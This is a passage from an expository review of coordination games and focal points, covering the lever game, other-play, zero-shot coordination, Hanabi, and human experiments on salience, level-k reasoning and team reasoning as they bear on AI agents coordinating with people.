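# Focal Points and Symmetry in Coordinating with People: Do Agents Trained to Avoid Arbitrary Choices Pick the Conventions People Expect?

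## What does it mean to treat options as interchangeable?

Coordination without communication is the problem of fitting one's choice to someone else's when the two cannot talk first. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd face this problem, as do two drivers who meet on a narrow lane. People often solve it by using cues unrelated to the payoffs, such as a famous place name or a habit that both sides grew up with. Since 2020, one line of machine learning research has instead trained artificial agents to disregard differences of name, colour or position that do not affect the payoffs, because an agent that picks arbitrarily among equivalent options will often pick differently from a stranger. Whether such agents suit human partners depends on how people treat equivalent options. Most of the vocabulary for that question comes from game theory.

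### Games with more than one right answer

In a coordination game, players do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination fits. *Convention* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and can go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Neither cares which, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they turn up at the same restaurant and 0 otherwise. Choices can also fit without being identical. When a phone call drops, one person should ring back and the other should wait, because if both ring back, both hear a busy signal.

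Both players going to Luigi's is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. So is both going to Fabio's. The concept explains why neither player would leave once both are at Luigi's, but not why either would go there in the first place. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to explain this with a general theory of how rational players select an equilibrium. In the restaurant game, their theory has each player choose at random, so the two miss each other half the time.

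People usually do better than that, partly because many coordination problems recur and a convention settles them. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of conventions in 1969. Take driving on the right. Everyone keeps right and expects everyone else to. Drivers rank the possible outcomes in roughly the same way. Each wants everyone to keep right if nearly everyone does, but would want everyone to keep left if nearly everyone kept left. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The convention is arbitrary because keeping left would also have worked. Philosophers have disputed almost every part of Lewis's definition, but its core has proved useful in other fields. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) applies it to a card game, where a convention gives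 an action a meaning beyond its direct effect.

Strangers who meet once have no shared precedent, but their options may still have labels. A label is a name, colour, position or other feature of an option that does not affect its payoff, such as the names "Luigi's" and "Fabio's". An option is salient if it stands out, as Luigi's would if it had the only lit sign on the street. A focal point is an option that players expect each other to choose because it stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea. When he asked people to name a time and place for an unarranged meeting in New York, most chose noon at Grand Central Station.

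The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that an option's salience does not by itself give anyone a reason to choose it, because a player cannot simply assume that the others will choose it too. Her objection is stronger when one of the players is a machine. The machine may register different features from those a person notices, or its designers may have built it to ignore the features a person would notice.

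A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves a game's rules and payoffs unchanged. In the dinner problem, swapping the names of the two restaurants is a symmetry because the payoffs stay the same. If Luigi's served better food, the swap would change the payoffs and would no longer be a symmetry. A player treats options as interchangeable when it gives the same probability to any two options that a symmetry exchanges, so it would choose each restaurant with probability one half.

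### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduced the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward. Otherwise, they receive nothing.

If all ten levers give a reward of 1 for a match and have no labels, the strangers can only choose at random. Whichever lever the first one pulls, the second matches it with probability 1/10, so the expected reward is 0.1, and further reasoning cannot improve it. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) raises the same difficulty for richer tasks, where removing arbitrary conventions does not settle what the agents should coordinate on if the candidates remain symmetric.

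If one lever's reward drops to 0.9 while the other nine stay at 1, two strangers who choose at random among the nine better levers match with probability 1/9, for an expected reward of about 0.11. If both choose the odd lever, they get 0.9 for certain, about eight times as much. The lever with the lowest reward is the best choice because it is structurally unique, meaning that no other lever has the same reward, however the levers are labeled.

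Hedging between the two plans does not help. Suppose each player pulls the odd lever with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. The expected reward is

0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9.

This curve is U-shaped, so its highest value is at one of its ends. It is 1/9 when *p* is 0 and 0.9 when *p* is 1. If the odd lever's reward were *x* instead of 0.9, always choosing it would still be best as long as *x* was greater than 1/9. A player also doesn't need much confidence that the partner will choose the odd lever. If the partner takes it with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random among the other nine, the odd lever earns 0.9*q* on average and any other lever earns (1 − *q*)/9. The odd lever is therefore the better choice once *q* passes about 0.11.

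Painting one of the nine better levers red doesn't change the payoffs, but if both players notice the colour, it gives them a new way to match, which pays 1 instead of 0.9. They can now coordinate using either the label or the payoff structure. If a player is sure that the partner will pull either the red lever or the odd one, and puts the chance of red at *r*, then red earns *r* on average and the odd lever earns 0.9(1 − *r*), so red is better when *r* is above about 0.47. Because the two payoffs are so close, the choice depends almost entirely on which lever the player expects the partner to pull.

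An agent that treats the nine better levers as interchangeable cannot favour the red one, so it pulls the odd lever, which pays 0.9. If its human partner pulls red, both get nothing, although each chose for a sensible reason. Whether people would pull red needs to be tested, because a lone 0.9 among 1s also stands out. How we judge the agent also depends on how its designer models the game. If the designer includes the paint as a fixed feature that both players can see and refer to, swapping the red lever with a plain one is no longer a symmetry, and the agent is free to choose red.

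### Partners from the same recipe and partners of any kind

Most tasks of interest run over many moves, and no player sees everything. Researchers model them as cooperative games with partial observation, formally called decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs). At each step, each player receives its own observation of the world's state and then acts. The players' combined actions change the state and produce one reward, which all players share.

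A player's history, written τ, is the record of what it has observed and done so far. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action after each history. The expected return *J*(π₁, π₂) is the average total reward when the first player follows π₁ and the second follows π₂. Later rewards usually count for less. The lever game has only one step, so *J* is the average reward from the two pulls.

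Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. In the lever game, training by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1 every time, but a second training run will probably settle on a different one of the nine. Cross-play means pairing agents from separate runs, which lowers the average reward to 1/9. Separate runs could have agreed only on the 0.9 lever, which self-play never settles on. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which robots learn by self-play to avoid collisions by swerving. Each run picks left or right at random, so robots from different runs collide half the time. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores therefore shows how much a team's success depends on private agreements.

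The "separate" agents nearly always come from one laboratory's program, run several times with different random seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this practice by varying the code as well. Average scores fell only slightly, from 4.89 within one implementation to 4.85 across implementations, so changing only the seed seems adequate for the one method and one game they tried.

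Zero-shot coordination makes cross-play a design goal. Hu and colleagues imagine several firms whose self-driving cars will meet in traffic. The firms may agree beforehand on a general training method but not on what the cars will do, and the cars must coordinate the first time they meet. Treutlein and colleagues propose a stricter interpretation, in which the parties may share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. One candidate method is other-play, which trains an agent with partners whose policies have been randomly relabelled.

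Ad hoc teamwork is the older and broader problem. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, describe strangers in a foreign park who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or first-aid training, and sometimes without a common language. They asked for an agent that performs well with any teammates it finds. To test such an agent, they proposed using it to replace a random member of a competent team and recording the team's score. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, write that the problem assumes that the agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, that it cannot change its teammates' policies, and that everyone shares an objective.

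Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can call for opposite behaviour in the same game. If an agent's partners learned the lever game by self-play, they never pull the 0.9 lever, so the agent would earn nothing by pulling it. Its best available plan is to pull one of the nine others and match its partner one time in nine. If the partners' designers all wanted zero-shot coordination, the agent should pull the 0.9 lever instead. Treutlein and colleagues use this example to distinguish the two problems, while the survey by Mirsky and colleagues classes zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. That classification is reasonable as far as rewards go, but it leaves out how the partners came to play as they do, which determines the best lever in this example.

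An agent that meets a person is doing ad hoc teamwork, even if its designers trained it for zero-shot coordination, because people have not agreed to anyone's training method. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) classifies the meeting this way. Those who use zero-shot methods anyway hope that people also bring a common high-level approach to coordination problems, for which the agreed algorithm is a stand-in. This hypothesis about people could be wrong, and one obvious reason for doubt is that Hu and colleagues define their setting as one in which the players share no meaningful labels.

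### Hanabi

Much of the evidence about agents and human conventions comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for artificial agents. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point for every card it places, so the maximum score is 25. Each player holds five cards in games of two or three players and four in larger games, and can see everyone's cards except their own.

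On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches. This costs one of eight shared hint tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws away a card, draws a new one and recovers a token.
- **Play.** The player tries to add a card to a stack. If the card is not the next one needed, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

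Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the players lose their third life, or when every player has had one last turn after someone draws the final card.

Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to state the colour and rank of all 25 cards it wants to play. Good teams therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content, as even beginners do in their first game. If a teammate points out a single red card, the holder can infer that it is playable, because the teammate would otherwise have little reason to mention it.

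Agents can also invent private codes. Hu and colleagues found one self-play agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while the agent it was paired with took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The five colours are interchangeable under the rules, since any of the 120 ways to permute them leaves the game unchanged. A code that depends on which colour a player names is therefore an arbitrary choice among equivalents, like settling on one of the nine levers. The ranks are not interchangeable, because every stack starts with a 1 and the deck holds different numbers of each rank.

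Scores from different Hanabi studies can't always be compared directly, because researchers differ in how they score a team that loses its third life. Under the published rules the team scores zero, and both Dizdarević and colleagues and *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022) follow them. In much of the earlier research, teams kept their points, as they did in Hu and colleagues' trial with human players. In that trial, people playing with an other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. If those games had counted as zero, the average could not have exceeded 13.75, even with a perfect 25 in every other game.

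People who play with an agent trained to disregard labels still see the names and colours, and their habits still affect how they play. Do people treat equivalent options alike, and should an agent that plays with them do so?

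## Do people coordinate on labels when the options pay the same?

People trying to match a stranger's choice favour some options over others even when every option pays the same. They choose heads over tails and 25 December over other dates, and they match far more often than they would by chance. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which each person chooses once among familiar words or shapes and doesn't care which option they match on. Labels help much less when players care even slightly which option that is.

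### Schelling's questions

The New York meeting was one of nine problems in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He posed them to what he admitted was an unscientific sample. In the simplest, two partners each name heads or tails and win a prize if they agree. Heads got 36 votes and tails 6. In another, everyone tried to tick the same square in a four-by-four grid. The upper left corner got 24 of 41 ticks, and all but three of the others fell on the same diagonal. When people could write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1.

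In some problems, no answer was clearly the most popular. In one, respondents had to circle one of six numbers: 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555. Of 41 people, 37 chose 7, 100 or 13, but 7 was only slightly more popular than 100, so many pairs would still have failed to match.

Schelling described an election in which voters win a reward only if they back the candidate who gets a majority on the second ballot. When Robinson had led Jones by 29 votes to 28 on the first ballot, 20 of 22 respondents voted for Robinson. Schelling then changed the first ballot to a tie at 28, expecting to show how hard it is to coordinate without a leader, but 16 of 18 respondents voted for Jones, apparently because Jones was higher on the list.

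Schelling stressed that what stands out depends on the time, the place and the people. His respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut. In a later interview with the Richmond Fed, he traced the popularity of Grand Central's information desk as a meeting place to the circumstances of male students in New England in the 1950s.

### Picking and matching

Perhaps most people say "heads" whenever someone mentions a coin, and Schelling's respondents matched without trying to. Testing this requires knowing what people say when they have no reason to match.

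Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared two groups. They told 88 people simply to give an answer to each question. Another 90 people answered the same questions with a reward for giving the same answer as a partner. Wang (2024), in *Coordination*, lists the most common answers to seven of the questions:

| Question | Most common answer when matching | Most common answer when picking |
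|---|---|---|
| Gender | Him (84%) | Him (53%) |
| Flower | Rose (67%) | Rose (35%) |
| Year | 1990 (61%) | 1971 (8%) |
| Colour | Red (59%) | Blue (39%) |
| Boy's name | John (50%) | John (9%) |
| Date | 25 December (44%) | 25 December (6%) |
| Number | 1 (40%) | 7 (11%) |

The share of the top answer is not quite the same as the chance that two people match, since they can also match on a less popular answer. The coordination index measures that chance directly. If *N* people answer a question and *mᵢ* of them give answer *i*, then

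*c* = Σ *mᵢ*(*mᵢ* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

The denominator is the number of ordered pairs of different people, and the numerator is the number of those pairs who agree. Suppose ten people name a colour, and six say red, three say blue and one says green. Then 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 of the 10 × 9 = 90 pairs agree, so *c* is 0.4. For Schelling's coin problem, *c* is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41), or about 0.75.

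The top answers alone put limits on *c*. In the matching group, 40 of the 90 people named 25 December, so *c* for dates was at least (40 × 39)/(90 × 89), or 0.19. In the picking group, no more than 5 of the 88 people named the same date. Each person therefore agreed with at most 4 of the other 87, so *c* was at most 4/87, or 0.05. Trying to match made agreement at least four times as likely. When the limits are calculated the same way for the other questions in the table, the two groups overlap only on colour.

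The matching group's answers were much more concentrated than the picking group's. If people trying to match had just followed their own first thoughts, the two groups' answers would have differed only by chance. The favourite answer also changed on three questions. People who were merely picking favoured 1971, which may have been a common birth year among them, 7 and blue, while those who wanted to match favoured 1990, 1 and red. A person whose first thought is "blue" but who answers "red" is using the label to coordinate with someone else. That person is also not simply predicting other people's first thoughts, at least not accurately, because the best reply to a group that tends to pick blue is blue. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, notes that Mehta and colleagues had a separate term, Schelling salience, for options that seem obvious to people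 looking for a way to coordinate.

An agent that disregards labels and picks heads or tails with equal probability matches one of Schelling's respondents half the time, whatever the respondent tends to choose. An agent that always says heads matches 36 times in 42, or 86%. This beats the 75% that two respondents would achieve with each other, because the agent never gives the minority answer. The gap between the two agents widens as the number of options grows. An agent that chooses evenly among all the days of the year matches a person about 0.3% of the time, while one that always names 25 December would have matched 44% of Mehta and colleagues' second group. To match people this often, an agent has to know which answer they favour.

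### When the players want different outcomes

In all these problems, the players care only about matching. Schelling believed that focal points would also work when each player preferred a different match, since a player who insists on their own preference risks getting nothing. He changed the coin problem so that player A received $3 and player B $2 if both said heads, and the reverse if both said tails. Heads was still the most common choice, picked by 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's.

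Schelling judged that the players had done substantially better than chance, which seems generous, since a random A and a random B would have matched 58% of the time, compared with 50% if both had flipped coins and 75% in the version without conflict. His results were more impressive where the convention was stronger. In one problem, three players called A, B and C each had to write the three letters in some order, and if all three lists agreed, the player whose letter came first won the most. Most players in every role wrote ABC, including 14 of the 16 C's, even though that order was the worst for them. A random trio would all have written ABC about 55% of the time, whereas three people choosing orders at random would agree less than 3% of the time.

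Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested the idea more carefully by comparing games with equal and unequal payoffs. In one game, people imagined that they and a University of Chicago student could each go to the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building across the street. In the equal version, both players received $100 if they met at either building. In the unequal version, one player received $100 and the other $110 if they met at one building, and the amounts were reversed at the other. A second game, played for real money, used the labels X and Y. In the equal version, each player received $5 if they chose the same label. In the unequal version, matching on X paid $5 to player 1 and $6 to player 2, and matching on Y did the opposite. The instructions are in the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*.

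People often matched by choosing the salient label when the payoffs were equal, but the label lost much of its effect when the payoffs differed. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* that in the two-option games, a difference of as little as 2% (ten cents on a $5 prize) pushed matching below the rate that random choice would have produced.

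It may seem odd that people who are trying to match could do worse than coin-flippers. Let *p* be the share of first players who choose X and *q* the share of second players who do. The chance of a match is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½).

The match rate falls below ½ only if most players in one role choose X and most in the other choose Y. For instance, if 70% of first players and 30% of second players choose X, they match 42% of the time. This can happen whether both sides hold out for their own favourite or both give way to the other's. A salient label ought to prevent it by drawing both sides to X.

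Suppose you get $5.00 if you and your partner both choose X and $5.10 if you both choose Y. If you care only about expected winnings, X is the better choice when you think your partner is more than about 50.5% likely to choose it, so the label only has to make X slightly more likely than Y. Most people in the game with equal payoffs evidently expected their partner to favor X. The ten-cent difference should hardly have mattered, but it gave the players a second consideration, which did not favor the same label for both of them.

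Later experiments show that a more conspicuous label can recover some of the lost coordination. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) had pairs choose a slice from a pie of two, three, seven or eleven slices, one red and the rest white. The payoffs ranged from £10 each to a severe conflict in which one player received £15 and the other £6, with the roles reversed on one of the white slices. With two slices, the results broadly reproduced the failure that Crawford and colleagues had found. With eleven, people chose red about 20% more often, with or without this kind of conflict, even though random choice would land on red one time in eleven instead of one in two. Conflict still made people less likely to choose red. Extra white slices mostly made no difference when the possible matches differed in inequality or total payoff.

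That comparison used 210 people, each of whom saw only one kind of pie. Another 98 people, who saw all four kinds, chose red more often in almost every game, and the number of slices no longer mattered. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that once people had recognised red as the solution for a pie of eleven slices, they applied it to a pie of two. If so, people can learn to rely on a label in one problem and then use it in another where it stands out less.

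Hiding the conflict was less successful. Isoni and colleagues placed two discs on a table between two players, who each chose one to claim. If both claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. One disc lay closer to each player, so distance was the obvious cue. People outside the laboratory seldom know exactly what an outcome is worth to someone else, and the researchers expected the cue to work better when players knew less about the payoffs. But players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than players who knew both players' payoffs. They failed to ignore what they knew, even though it could not help them coordinate. When nobody knew the exact values, the cue helped more, but still less than in games without conflict.

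Such conflicts can't arise in the cooperative games researchers use to train agents, because all the players share one reward. But someone working with a robot may want the job done and still care who does the tedious part. The experiments suggest that even a minor preference like this could prevent coordination on an otherwise obvious solution.

### When several options are famous

Labels can also fail to help players coordinate when their interests agree completely. Gneezy and Rottenstreich showed this in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (2024) with sets of two American presidents and one Chinese city. Students in San Diego won $5 if they chose the same item as a partner. Each student first shuffled cards showing the items, so that nobody could coordinate by choosing the first or last one.

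When students chose among James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the only city. When the presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22% chose Tianjin, and the rest divided almost evenly between the two presidents. Two students chosen at random would have matched about 47% of the time with the obscure presidents and 34% with the famous ones, barely above the 33% expected from random choice. Tianjin's obscurity was not the whole problem, because when Gneezy and Rottenstreich replaced it with Shanghai alongside Lincoln and Washington, 38% chose Shanghai and the students matched no more often than chance.

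The experimenters asked other students to find the odd one out, and 80% of them named Tianjin, even when it appeared alongside Lincoln and Washington. So most people could identify an option that would have let them coordinate, but few chose it. Gneezy and Rottenstreich suggest that famous names lead people to think about which name others would pick, instead of looking for a rule that everyone could follow.

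An agent's designer needs to observe what people choose when they are trying to match, with the same alternatives in front of them. Asking people which option stands out as different is not a reliable substitute. In the game with Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin, an agent programmed to choose that option would have matched 22% of its human partners, fewer than if it had chosen at random.

### From a single choice to a long task

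*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* explains that experimenters have often used games in which each player moves once, at the same time, with little communication, because these are easier to control. But an agent that plays Hanabi or works beside someone in a kitchen makes many choices in a row, and the partners can watch each other as they go.

Even a good focal point may not be enough if a task requires many matches and offers no chance to recover from a miss. For example, if two people face ten independent choices and have a 75% chance of matching on each, as in Schelling's coin problem, they match on all ten only about 6% of the time.

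Longer tasks also contain more cues, and the cues can conflict. Wang describes another experiment by Mehta and colleagues, in which people assigned circles to the left or right side of a picture and won if a partner assigned every circle the same way. People could give each circle to the nearer side (closeness) or give both sides equal numbers (equality). When these principles agreed, 74% of people chose the same assignment in one picture and 68% did in another. In a picture where they conflicted, 45% followed equality and 29% followed closeness. An agent that had correctly learned that people use closeness would have failed to match most people's assignments in that picture.

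People in a longer task can learn from their mistakes, so where they start may matter less. Wang reports an experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle (1998) in which a sender privately learned which of two types she was and sent one of two meaningless symbols to a receiver, who had to choose the action that suited her type. At first, only about half of the play fitted a shared code. By the twentieth round, the figure was 95% in one session and 100% in another. It reached only 72% when players saw just their own past matches. Much of the learning therefore depended on seeing what everyone else had done, and a person and an agent who meet for the first time have no such public record.

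In theory, one partner can also lead the other away from a poor convention. Rasmusen gives an example with twenty rounds. If two players settle on a poor action, each earns 5 a round, or 100 in total. If one switches to the best action in the first round, that player loses 500 because their actions don't match. If the other then follows, each earns 100 in each of the remaining nineteen rounds, and the leader finishes with 1,400. The partner follows because there is a small chance that the leader can't play anything else, in which case matching the leader is better than continuing to mismatch. This works only if the partner can see the move, understand it and still have time to benefit from it.

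A single message can replace a focal point. Wang also gives results from Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1990), who studied a two-option game in which the players preferred different matches. In the later rounds, pairs failed to match 59% of the time without communication, 4% when one player could send a message first, and 42% when both could, since two messages can conflict. A hint in Hanabi can partly serve the same purpose, but the rules limit what it can state, and the partner has to know how to read it.

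A bad start therefore matters more when players lose more from their first mistakes. In the game with two symbols, players who guessed wrong lost one round's payoff and could try again. In Hanabi, a team can lose its third life, which ends the game, before either partner has worked out what the other's hints mean.

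## When do people choose the structurally unique option, and how do they reason?

An option can stand out because of its label, as 25 December does among dates, or because nothing else in the game is like it, as with the 0.9 lever. Two strangers who understand the rules could both pick out that lever without sharing a culture. In the closest human version of the game, few people chose the unique option when the others paid slightly more, even though they had no good way to agree on one of the others. Many more chose it when it was the only option that split the money equally.

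### A lever game with three options

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, had 126 students in Trento play eighteen games. In each game, two students saw the same three circles, all of one colour, and each chose a circle without communicating. If they chose the same circle, each earned the amount it showed for them, and otherwise they earned nothing. In the game most like the lever game, two circles offered €10 to each player and the third offered €9 to each.

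Only 13.5% of the students chose the €9 circle. The others split between the two €10 circles without much agreement, so two randomly paired students who saw the same layout would have matched about 41% of the time and earned about €4 each on average. If both had chosen the €9 circle, they would have earned €9 each.

The students' choices give little sign that they expected to agree on a position, such as the circle on the left. Over the eighteen games, only nine of the 126 students favoured some position strongly enough to fail a statistical test that about six would have failed by chance.

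With these students as partners, an agent that always took the unique circle would have earned about €1.20 a game. An agent that picked one of the €10 circles at random would have earned about €4.30. The comparison depends on how many better-paying rivals there are. Suppose *n* options pay 10, one pays 9, and the partner takes the 9 with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random among the rest. The 9 is the better choice when 9*q* > 10(1 − *q*)/*n*, or

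*q* > 10/(9*n* + 10).

The threshold is 36% with two better options, 22% with four and 11% with nine. The students' 13.5% is far below the threshold for the game they played. It would be just above the threshold in the ten-lever game, if people chose the odd lever as often there.

### Predicting the partner, or planning for both

Economists have two main explanations of how people choose in such games. Level-k theory assumes that people reason a few steps beyond someone who does not reason strategically. A level-0 player usually chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but each player replies to a mixture of all the levels below.

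A level-0 partner in the Trento game picks each circle a third of the time. Choosing a €10 circle then earns €3.33 on average and choosing the €9 circle earns €3, so a level-1 player takes a €10 circle. A level-2 player expects this and does the same. Nobody above level 0 takes the €9 circle, and most of the students didn't take it either.

The same theory can explain the use of labels if level-0 players choose whatever comes to mind first. An option has primary salience if it tends to come to mind. It has secondary salience for a player if it is the best reply to what the player thinks will come to the partner's mind. Someone whose favourite flower is the tulip may still say "rose" because they expect their partner to think of roses.

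Crawford and colleagues explain their Chicago results by adding the assumption that level-0 players choose the option that pays them most and use the label only to break ties. When X pays player 1 $5 and player 2 $6, and Y does the reverse, a level-0 player 1 chooses Y and a level-0 player 2 chooses X. Level-1 players match the other's level-0 choice, so player 1 chooses X and player 2 chooses Y. Two players at the same level always fail to coordinate. When payoffs are equal, level-0 players follow the label, and higher levels make the same choice.

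An option has Schelling salience if some rule for choosing would lead everyone who followed it to that option, regardless of which option anyone thinks of first. "Take the only one of its kind" is such a rule when exactly one option is unlike the rest, but "take an option with the highest payoff" is not when several options share that payoff.

Team reasoning turns a similar idea into a theory of choice. A team reasoner asks what would be best for the two players together and then does their own part, without first predicting what the partner will do. In the version that Faillo and colleagues test, the players rank outcomes by a group payoff that treats them alike, rises with what either one earns and doesn't favour risk or inequality. They also have to rule out plans they can't carry out, such as both taking the same €10 circle when neither can say which one. If they choose among the €10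 circles, the best they can do is each pick one at random, which is worth €5 on average. The other circle is worth €9, so they should both take it.

A label on one of the €10 circles could reverse this advice, but it would have to be very conspicuous. If each player independently finds a given circle more noticeable with probability *q*, the rule "take the more noticeable €10 circle" makes them match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². To be worth as much as a certain €9, the rule must produce a match 90% of the time, which requires *q* to be about 0.95. Bright paint might make one circle that noticeable, but position had a much weaker effect. In one layout, the students who passed over the unique circle chose left over right by 218 to 129 across the eighteen games, which gives only a 53% chance of a match.

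### Amsterdam and Nottingham

Level-k theory and team reasoning often recommend the same choice. If one option pays both players 10 and another pays both 9, both theories predict that people will choose the 10, and almost everyone does. Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) therefore looked for games where the predictions differ, and ran experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

Some of their games had several options that paid 10 and one that paid 9. The options had different labels, but these were hard for players to describe and so offered little help. With four 10s and one 9, team reasoners always choose the 9, while level-k players above level 0 never do. Other games had equal payoffs and more meaningful labels, which let the researchers compare matching with picking, as Mehta and colleagues had done. Under cognitive hierarchy theory, players coordinate by building on what pickers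 favour, whereas team reasoners can choose an odd one out that hardly anyone would pick for its own sake.

Faillo and colleagues recount that in the games with a lone 9, large majorities in Amsterdam chose it. In Nottingham, players chose all five options about equally often, which neither theory predicts. Each option would have matched about a fifth of partners there, so choosing a 10 would have earned about 2 on average, slightly more than the roughly 1.8 from choosing the 9.

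The experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham had similar designs, but the equal-payoff games mixed in with these games had different labels at each site. In Amsterdam, the best answers to the equal-payoff games were odd ones out. Bardsley and colleagues suggested that players there got used to looking for the odd label and then looked for the odd payoff too. Rojo Arjona and colleagues' participants seem to have learned similarly, coming to rely on a red slice after seeing pies of several sizes. Bardsley and colleagues' explanation is still a conjecture, because their two experiments also took place in different cities with different people. Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in Amsterdam and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in Nottingham. Drawing also on questionnaire answers, they concluded that how people reason depends on the context.

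Other evidence about labels also poses problems for both level-k theory and team reasoning. Labels with uniquely unpleasant associations often work well as focal points, although someone who is merely picking might be expected to prefer a smiling face to a sad one. A level-k theorist can reply that level-0 players are drawn to odd ones out, but Faillo and colleagues cite experiments in which that assumption did poorly in other types of game. Team reasoning has trouble explaining behavior when players' interests conflict. It implies that people who can coordinate on the Sears Tower when the payoffs are equal should also manage it when the payoffs differ by a few dollars, but in Chicago they often failed. Crawford and colleagues' version of level-k theory explains this failure, but not why labels still helped somewhat in bargaining games with the same payoff structure and a different description.

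### When the unique option is also the fair one

The rest of the Trento games show how quickly people's choices can change with the payoffs. Every game had two interchangeable or mirror-image circles and one that was unlike them, and team reasoning always recommends the unique circle. The proportion of students who chose it ranged from 1.6% to 97.6%. Seven of the games show most of the pattern:

| The two similar circles | The unique circle | Chose the unique circle |
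|---|---|---|
| €10 each | €9 each | 13.5% |
| €10 each | €11 for one player, €9 for the other | 17.5% |
| €10 each | €11 each | 96.0% |
| €10 and €9, or the reverse | €9 for one player, €8 for the other | 5.6% |
| €10 and €9, or the reverse | €8 each | 43.7% |
| €10 and €9, or the reverse | €9 each | 69.0% |
| €11 and €9, or the reverse | €10 each | 88.9% |

People chose the unique circle much more often when it paid both players equally. Only 5.6% took it when it paid €9 to one player and €8 to the other, but most took it when it paid €9 to both. Even when it paid only €8 each, and either of the other circles would have paid both players more, 43.7% took it. Many people also chose the unique circle when its payoffs were unequal but closer than those of the similar circles, with 69% taking it when it paid €11 and €10 and the similar ones paid €12 and €9. When these payoffs were swapped,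 19.8% took it.

The many students who took €9 each are likely to have noticed that only one circle treated them alike and that they could both find it. Level-k theory can't explain their choice. A level-1 player, who expects a partner to choose at random, prefers the circle that offers them €10. A level-2 player takes the circle that offers the partner €10, and higher levels alternate between these two circles. Adding a dislike of inequality doesn't solve the problem, because a level-1 player would have to prefer €9 for both to €10 for themselves and €9 for the other player, giving up a euro to avoid being ahead when nobody else gains from it.

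Team reasoning has the opposite problem, because it can't explain why so few students chose the circle that paid each player €9 when the others paid each player €10. Faillo and colleagues consider a population that mixes naive and sophisticated team reasoners. The naive ones see that €10 each is best but don't notice that they have no way to agree on which €10 circle to choose. The sophisticated ones notice this, but avoid the €9 circle if they expect a naive partner. This mix could account for the main patterns in Trento, though not for the way conflict weakens the effect of labels in other experiments.

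Most of the students chose as level-k theory predicts in some games and as team reasoning predicts in others. Fewer than 10% might have used team reasoning in every game. An agent therefore couldn't tell how a person would reason in one of these games just from how that person had reasoned in another.

People's own explanations also vary with the game. In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, van Elten and Penczynski (2019) gave players a financial incentive to explain their thinking to others in their group. Team reasoning played an important part in how people coordinated when the payoffs were symmetric, but with asymmetric payoffs they used level-k reasoning and often failed to match. Faillo and colleagues report that, in a 2015 account of such messages by the same two researchers, players very seldom mentioned the difficulty of agreeing on one of two equivalent options. If people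 don't think of that difficulty, they have no reason to choose the 0.9 lever, which pays less than the others.

### Noticing what a partner may miss

A player who sees the unique option must still judge whether their partner has seen it. Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory, introduced in 1993, addresses this problem. A player's frame is the set of features that come to mind when they look at the options. Players can follow only rules that use features in their frame, so someone who hasn't thought about size can't follow the rule "take the smallest."

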